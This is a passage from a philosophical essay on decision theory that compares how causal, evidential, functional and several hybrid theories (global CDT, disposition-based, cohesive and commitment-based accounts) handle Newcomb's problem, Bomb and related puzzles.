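A defender of CDT can draw a different tree. She knows that she is real, so she treats the simulation as part of her surroundings. Her tree begins with a chance node that fills the box with some fixed probability, and then she chooses. In this tree, taking both boxes is best overall and at every node. In any tree where chance has fixed probabilities and the player always knows where she is and remembers how she got there, the best overall strategy is also best at every node she might reach. The two sides disagree about the boxes because only one tree treats the simulation's choice as the player's own.

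A commenter on cousin_it's post recognises this limitation. A tree has an uncontroversial best strategy, but we still need a theory to explain why the tree should be drawn one way and not another. The same problem arose with the graphs that Yudkowsky and Soares use.

The trees do help explain the complaint about Procreation. For an FDT agent, her father's decision and her own belong to the same information set. For a CDT agent whose father followed FDT, the father's decision is a chance event. The two agents are playing different games, so we can't tell who played better by comparing their payoffs. In Procreation*, every agent's decision belongs to the same information set as her father's, so everyone plays the same game.

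By this standard Newcomb's Revenge is fair after all, because one can draw a tree that includes the simulated Newcomb's problem. The best strategy is to two-box there, and a UDT agent who knows the tree does so. But a defender of CDT would object to counting a simulation or a father as the same player as the agent, and the standard gives her no reason to count them that way.

According to cousin_it, the model also can't represent Agent Simulates Predictor, where the difficulty is what the agent can prove, and lacks the detail to handle a coin toss based on mathematics. One of Schwarz's commenters makes a similar proposal, in which each thought experiment becomes a program that takes a strategy and returns a score. A decision theory passes if its strategy gets the highest score, and the commenter claims that only FDT passes every test. Schwarz replies that someone still has to decide what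 counts as passing, and that by his standard FDT fails them all.

### Should a theory recommend itself?

Demski has another argument that seems to avoid the dispute about scoring. If a CDT agent could choose a decision procedure for problems she will face later, she would often choose FDT, because that would cause predictors to treat her better. EDT agents would often choose it too, and FDT agents would keep it. So FDT often seems to be the better theory to have, even by the standards of CDT and EDT.

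Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, FDT is "reflectively stable in fair problems". An FDT agent holding a blackmail letter wouldn't want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay. If she were the sort of person who would switch, the blackmailer would have foreseen it, and she would receive more threats.

But a CDT agent would change only how she handles future forecasts, as with precommitment. Suppose one perfect predictor examines an agent on Monday and another examines her on Wednesday. On Tuesday, she can take a pill that changes how she makes decisions. On Thursday, she faces a Newcomb problem set by each of them. A CDT agent would use the pill to become someone who one-boxes for Wednesday's predictor and two-boxes for Monday's. Her results compare with the alternatives as follows:

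| Agent | Monday's predictor | Wednesday's predictor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, without the pill | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| CDT, with the pill | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| FDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

Some people call the theory she ends up with "son-of-CDT". A commenter on *Can you control the past* points out that agents who follow it would two-box for the earlier predictor even if that predictor had foreseen the change. The commenter doesn't think this is sane, and concludes that a CDT agent can't repair herself completely. A defender of CDT can say that treating the two predictors differently is sensible, since the pill affects only one of the forecasts.

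It is also unclear how much a theory's recommending itself counts in its favor. An agent who always picks the alphabetically first option would choose alphabetical decision theory over causal, evidential and functional decision theory, but nobody would take that as evidence for it. FDT agents also wouldn't always keep FDT. If a mind reader were about to give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows CDT, an FDT agent would take a pill that made her a CDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares can call that problem unfair, but then the argument from stability relies on their notion of fairness, which their critics reject.

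It is more worrying if a decision theory doesn't recommend itself. It would be odd if the correct account of rational choice told people to stop choosing rationally. Bentham's Bulldog replies that a decision theory tells people which decisions are wise, not which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI. One commenter accuses him of winning the argument by definition. Still, the distinction makes sense. A person could have good reason to take a pill that makes her irritable if being irritable would scare off a mugger, but that wouldn't make irritability wise.

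Defenders of CDT do have to accept that an agent can sometimes rationally choose a plan but not rationally carry out every step of it. Schwarz finds that an attractive form of CDT has this result in a version of one of Ahmed's cases. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the correct theory would put an agent in conflict with her later self in this way, while Burgess and Joyce accept such conflicts.

The comparison also has to give both agents the same opportunities. Another commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay considers an employer who won't hire anyone he expects to steal from him. A CDT agent loses the job if we stipulate that she can't commit herself to honesty. But if she can adopt FDT before the employer decides, she can commit herself after all. The commenter asks why this should be the only kind of commitment open to her. If she can also bind herself in some other way, she can get the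 job without adopting FDT.

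## Can another theory keep the gains without the strange advice?

An agent who can commit herself in some other way doesn't need FDT to win a suspicious employer's trust. Several philosophers have built theories on this idea. They accept that being a one-boxer can be beneficial, but they attribute the benefit to the agent's character, wants or plans, so they don't have to suppose that a function gives an output it can't give.

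### Judging acts and dispositions separately

MacAskill ends *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* with an alternative called global causal decision theory. It applies the standard of CDT to anything we can assess, including acts, dispositions and sets of rules. The right act or disposition is the one whose effects have the highest expected utility. A disposition to cooperate can have effects that no single act of cooperating has, because other people may notice it and treat the agent better. So MacAskill can say that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma and still say that it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. The second claim depends on circumstances, such as whether the agent will face the dilemma repeatedly or whether others can tell what she is like.

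The view rests on a distinction from moral philosophy. A criterion of rightness states what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is the method someone uses to choose. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but a player does better by following rules such as not bringing her queen out too early than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, an act utilitarian thinks the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but she may produce more of it by almost never lying than by calculating each time whether a lie would help.

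MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares blur this distinction. CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts. When Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents get more of what they want out of life, they seem to recommend a procedure and then call an act right because it conforms to the best procedure. As a procedure, FDT has to compete with rough rules of thumb, since no human brain could constantly do the calculations that any of these theories requires.

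He adds that the best procedure depends on what the world is like, but one of his examples is doubtful. He would hope that his child followed EDT if she might have a gene that causes cancer. But following EDT wouldn't remove the gene, so by the causal standard he is defending, it would only deprive her of the pleasure of smoking.

MacAskill applies global CDT to the prisoner's dilemma, blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker, and it extends easily to Newcomb's problem. Acquiring a disposition to one-box before the forecast is as valuable as binding oneself to one-box, but after the forecast the disposition can only cost the agent $1,000. Taking both boxes is the right act throughout, whether or not the boxes are transparent.

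In Bomb, the agent should take Right. But if she could have shaped her disposition before the predictor forecast her response to a visible bomb, the best disposition to acquire would have been one to take Left. Global CDT therefore approves of being someone who would take the bomb, although MacAskill doesn't draw this conclusion. He could accept it, because he thinks a rational disposition can lead to an irrational act.

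The main drawback is that the two verdicts conflict when the agent has to choose. If she follows global CDT's verdict on acts, she takes both boxes, and a predictor who foresees this leaves box B empty. To get the million, she needs a disposition that she won't reconsider after the forecast, even though by then global CDT favours dropping it. MacAskill has in mind people who keep promises and stick up for their friends without analysing the consequences each time. Such a person gets the million because she doesn't consult global CDT when she chooses. I don't think this makes the view inconsistent, since a criterion can be correct even if nobody consults it. But if an agent with the best disposition asks what to do about the bomb, global CDT's answer is that she should take Right, which her disposition stops her from doing.

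### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz keeps CDT but changes the agent's utilities, which gets some of the same benefits without asking anyone to act irrationally. Situations like blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma have come up often in our evolutionary history, so one might expect evolution to have favoured people who refuse blackmail and cooperate. Schwarz thinks evolution could have done this by giving people pride and concern for others, and he would build the same traits into an agent designed for a world like ours.

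In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, Twinky and her clone each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose Twinky cares about her clone's years in prison as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, they serve two years in total if Twinky stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten years either way. Staying silent is never worse and sometimes better, so CDT recommends it whatever she thinks her clone will do.

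This takes a great deal of concern. If Twinky minds her clone's years only half as much as her own, the costs in years are:

| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 1.5 | 10 |
| Twinky confesses | 5 | 7.5 |

Under CDT, she should now do whatever she is confident her clone will do. Two clones who expect each other to confess would therefore both confess. FDT agents with the same preferences would stay silent, because they compare 1.5 with 7.5.

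Pride works similarly against blackmail. Someone who would rather bring his blackmailer down than pay has an ordinary causal reason to refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this leaves him alone. The victim of the mechanical blackmailer would refuse only if satisfying his pride were worth more than $999,000 to him. But someone that proud would also refuse a blackmailer who threatens everyone regardless of what they would do, whereas an FDT agent would pay. His pride doesn't vary with how well the blackmailer predicts people, so whether it helps him depends on which kind of blackmailer is more common.

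Schwarz accepts that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, whether they are closed or transparent, but this doesn't worry him because he thinks such situations practically never arise. A designer could make her dislike taking the second box more than she values $1,000, and CDT would then recommend leaving it, but that just builds the disputed answer into her preferences. In Bomb she would take Right, since neither pride nor concern for others gives her a reason to burn in an empty universe. The proposal avoids FDT's strange advice, but its agent doesn't get the million, and a purely selfish twin still gets five years in prison.

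### Can a disposition make an act right?

David Gauthier goes further than MacAskill in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. He thinks a disposition to choose in a certain way is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other, and that an act is rational if it expresses a rational disposition. MacAskill instead judges acts directly by their effects.

In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Justin Fisher finds important problems in Gauthier's version and defends a revised one. He argues that his theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality. He doesn't think intuitions about cases give anyone a strong reason to choose between his theory and CDT.

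If these theories assess dispositions as they stood before the forecast, they recommend one-boxing, even when the agent can see the million. By the same reasoning, they recommend taking Left in Bomb if the predictor forecast the agent's response to a visible bomb. So, unlike global CDT, they still imply that burning to death is the rational act.

*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* disputes the inference from a desirable disposition to a rational act. It criticises what it calls the "Eliezer-Gauthier methodology", which starts with the agents who leave with the most money and works back to a theory of what is reasonable. Like Lewis, it holds that being rewarded for irrationality doesn't make a person's acts reasonable. Rachel, a two-boxer, doesn't envy the choice made by Irene, a one-boxer. MacAskill would agree with this objection, although he and Gauthier might recommend the same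 disposition.

These theories also need a time at which to assess the disposition. Fisher calls it the "critical point" and places it before the prediction. If the predictor examined the universe before the agent was born, the critical point must also come before her birth. The relevant disposition is then the tendency of the world at that time to produce someone who one-boxes. The agent still gets the million, but it is hard to call that tendency her disposition.

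### Plans the agent would have made

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) argues for judging acts by plans. He starts with a case that has no predictor. Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many pieces: half of it, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, each offer coming twice as fast as the one before. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, and each piece is worth a proportionate amount. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10 units.

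Taking any given piece makes Eve slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, because one more piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number. CDT and EDT therefore tell her to take every piece, and she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had stopped after 100 pieces, she would have had nearly the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

Meacham also discusses a case in which a man is trying to avoid Death, who has already predicted which city he will be in and is waiting there. The man starts halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour from each, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat anyone still in the desert. Each step towards a city makes him more confident that Death is there, so, following CDT, he turns round. He wanders back and forth for four hours and then hurries to the nearer city.

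Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who described Eve's case in 2004, blame her inability to bind herself rather than the theory she follows. Meacham answers that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different situation with more options, and that her success in it doesn't excuse a theory that leads her to ruin when she can't. He compares the excuse to saying that a theory's failures don't count if the agent could have avoided them by tossing a coin. Schwarz has defended the idea that ideally rational agents must be able to randomise, and he has some sympathy with the parallel claim that they must be able to bind themselves.

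Meacham thinks an inability to bind oneself would be a good excuse only if no other rule did better. He then offers one that does, called cohesive decision theory. It ranks strategies by this sum:

```
CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w)
```

Here S is a complete strategy, which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, and w is a possible world. iu(w) is the utility she initially assigns to w, and ic(w : S) is her initial degree of belief in w, supposing that she follows S. She finds the strategy with the highest total and performs the act it assigns to her present situation. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do at the start if she could have.

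She needn't have made any plan, and here Meacham disagrees with Gauthier and with the philosophers Michael Bratman and Edward McClennen. In Eve's case, one more piece is always slightly better, so no strategy is the best, and Meacham lets her follow any that comes close enough. Cohesive decision theory therefore permits her to stop after 100 pieces but doesn't require it. The other three theories would require her to stop there if she had planned to.

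The supposition in the formula can be evidential or causal. On the evidential version, an agent one-boxes even when she can see the million, which Meacham himself lists as a counterintuitive result. The causal version seems to give the same advice only if she could have influenced the forecast, so not when the forecast was made before she was born. Fisher would move the critical point back so that she one-boxes in that case too.

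Meacham was writing nine years before Bomb, but the evidential version of his theory seems to recommend Left, because taking the bomb looks like the better strategy by the agent's initial degrees of belief. He defends choosing by initial rather than current beliefs on the grounds that a rule is justified to the extent that its advice is intuitively correct. By that standard, most people's reaction to Bomb counts heavily against his rule.

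Cohesive decision theory also gives poor advice to people who won't follow their own best plan. Meacham imagines an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best complete strategy is to go and stay sober, so the theory recommends going. It is also unclear which of a person's beliefs count as initial. The first beliefs she had as a child seem an arbitrary choice, so Meacham prefers the beliefs she ought to have without any evidence. But philosophers dispute whether there is only one such set. The same problem arises for UDT's prior.

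### A decision that causes the forecast

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that CDT itself recommends one-boxing. He had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976 but had come to hear self-pity in the standard explanation of why two-boxers aren't rich.

He finds his argument easier to see in Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours and then wear off. A brain scanner checks her intention, and if she has it, she gets the money whether or not she later drinks. By noon she will have no reason to drink, and if she knows this, it is hard to see how she can form the intention.

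Spohn replies that the scientist is asking her to decide before midnight. Her decision then causes her both to get the money and to drink. Since $10,000 is worth a few hours of sickness, she should decide to drink. Being decided, in his strong sense, includes refusing to reconsider, so at noon she drinks without further thought.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the agent's decision also influences the forecast. Spohn contrasts this with an earlier diagram by Ellery Eells, who developed the tickle defence:

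```
Eells:   hidden cause → decision → act
         hidden cause → forecast

Spohn:   decision → act
         decision → forecast
```

On Eells's diagram, the tickle defence applies, so the agent takes both boxes. On Spohn's, she should decide to one-box, because that decision has the best effects. If we leave the decision out of the diagram, an arrow seems to run backwards from the act to the forecast, but Spohn says this arrow only reflects their common cause.

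He uses the smoking lesion to show that this isn't EDT. In his version, he agrees with CDT that the agent should smoke. But if the desire to smoke itself caused cancer, she should try not to have it.

Both Spohn and functional decision theorists trace the act and the forecast to a common source. For Spohn, this source is a mental event that happens before the forecast and could have gone differently without any change in mathematics. But his argument doesn't apply to twins in separate rooms, since neither twin's decision causes the other's.

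In the usual story, though, the agent first hears of the problem when she is standing in front of the boxes, after the forecast has been made. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, just by being rational, and that deliberating only reveals this to her. He compares this to believing that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about the question. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. I think the comparison hides the difficulty, because a lifelong follower of standard CDT was also committed all along, but to taking both boxes. If deliberating reveals that commitment, she hears Spohn's argument too late for it to affect whether the million is in her box.

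Schwarz has a different objection to defending one-boxing by appeal to an earlier commitment. He thinks a person who has bound herself no longer decides anything when the time comes, but carries out the plan like an automaton. On his view, a rational agent might therefore end up one-boxing, but once she is in front of the boxes she can't rationally decide to do it.

Poellinger's reply to Spohn, *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, also arrives at one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to an ordinary causal model. Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, compare a decision to a golf swing, which works only if the player follows through after the ball has gone. They argue that a rational person's states of mind are coherent over time, and that this coherence links her choice to the forecast through a common cause. Their argument doesn't require her to have decided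 early, but a two-boxer can reply that her own states of mind have been just as coherent.

### Keeping faith with one's past self

The July 2026 essay that introduced Bomb* proposes separating decision theory, the study of which choices are rational, from "commitment theory", the study of how people should bind their future selves to be irrational. Nearly everyone agrees that someone who expects blackmail should commit herself to refusing if she can. The essay therefore recommends making one general commitment now, the "great commitment", to do whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to. Someone who makes this commitment acts like an FDT agent. She pays Parfit's driver, even though she thinks paying is irrational, because she has become the kind of person who pays.

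*His Bomb* is a story about someone who made the commitment long ago. She sees the bomb, panics and wants to take Right. Then she works out that, before the forecast, she would have accepted the tiny risk of burning to avoid the glitter. She screams at the dead predictor, weeps, reaches for Right and finds she can't take it. More than an hour later she takes Left, because anything else would betray her past self. The author thinks this makes it at least conceivable that a real person would take Left. He compares the commitment to resolving at night to get up early, and says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep it with their life at stake.

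The story makes her behaviour easier to understand without requiring anyone to call it rational, but the advice is still to take Left and burn. MacAskill could agree that she had a good disposition and acted irrationally, and he would add that she should have taken Right.

The loyalty that makes the story moving also depends on her having committed herself. Suppose instead that someone first hears of predictors when she reads about the bomb in front of her. Perhaps she would have made the commitment if she had thought of it, but she didn't, so she has no commitment to betray. A woman who would have sold her car for $5,000 yesterday doesn't owe it today to a buyer who never asked. Without an actual commitment, the only remaining argument is that taking Left belongs to the best policy, which Demski has already argued.

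Perhaps the agent could make the commitment on the spot. The author calls this commitment good by definition, but by causal standards that is true only of commitments that can still influence a forecast. The author replies that this doesn't matter for us, because nobody modelled us closely enough before we committed ourselves. That is plausible for real people, but in Bomb* the predictor is long dead, and the story doesn't establish that the agent committed herself before he made his forecast.

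An actual commitment to oneself is also weaker than a promise to a friend, which can't be cancelled without the friend's agreement. Someone who commits to herself can let herself off, and nobody else can complain. The commitment therefore has to hold as a fact about her psychology, much like MacAskill's dispositions or Spohn's refusal to reconsider. The author also thinks his framing is incomplete. He expects that anyone who wants to show that taking Left maximises utility will have to face questions about changing the past and alternate realities.

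Meacham avoids the problem of the missing commitment by not requiring one, but he then has to justify his rule by its advice, which includes taking the bomb. Spohn does require a commitment, so to avoid the problem he has to say that rational people made it without noticing.

None of these accounts makes it right both to leave the $1,000 when the million is visible and to take Right when the bomb is visible. Leaving the $1,000 and taking the box with the bomb both mean accepting a certain loss because a plan or disposition looked good beforehand, and none of the accounts has a rule that distinguishes them. In the table, the predictor is extremely accurate and forecasts how the agent would respond to full boxes or a visible bomb. "Inferred" marks an answer that follows from an account's rule rather than from its author's statement.

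| Account | Closed box | Both boxes visibly full | Visible bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global CDT, right act | Both boxes | Both boxes (inferred) | Right |
| Global CDT, best disposition before the forecast | One box (inferred) | Leave the $1,000 (inferred) | Left (inferred) |
| CDT with different wants (Schwarz) | Both boxes | Both boxes | Right (inferred) |
| Gauthier and Fisher | One box (inferred) | Leave the $1,000 (inferred) | Left (inferred) |
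| Meacham, evidential version | One box (inferred) | Leave the $1,000 | Left (inferred) |
| Meacham, causal version | One box if binding could have influenced the forecast (inferred) | Leave the $1,000 on the same condition (inferred) | Left on the same condition (inferred) |
| Spohn | One box; disputed if she first hears of the problem after the forecast | Leave the $1,000 if she had decided before the forecast (inferred) | Left if she had decided before the forecast (inferred) |
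| Commitment theory | One box (inferred) | Leave the $1,000 (inferred) | Left; disputed if she never made the commitment |
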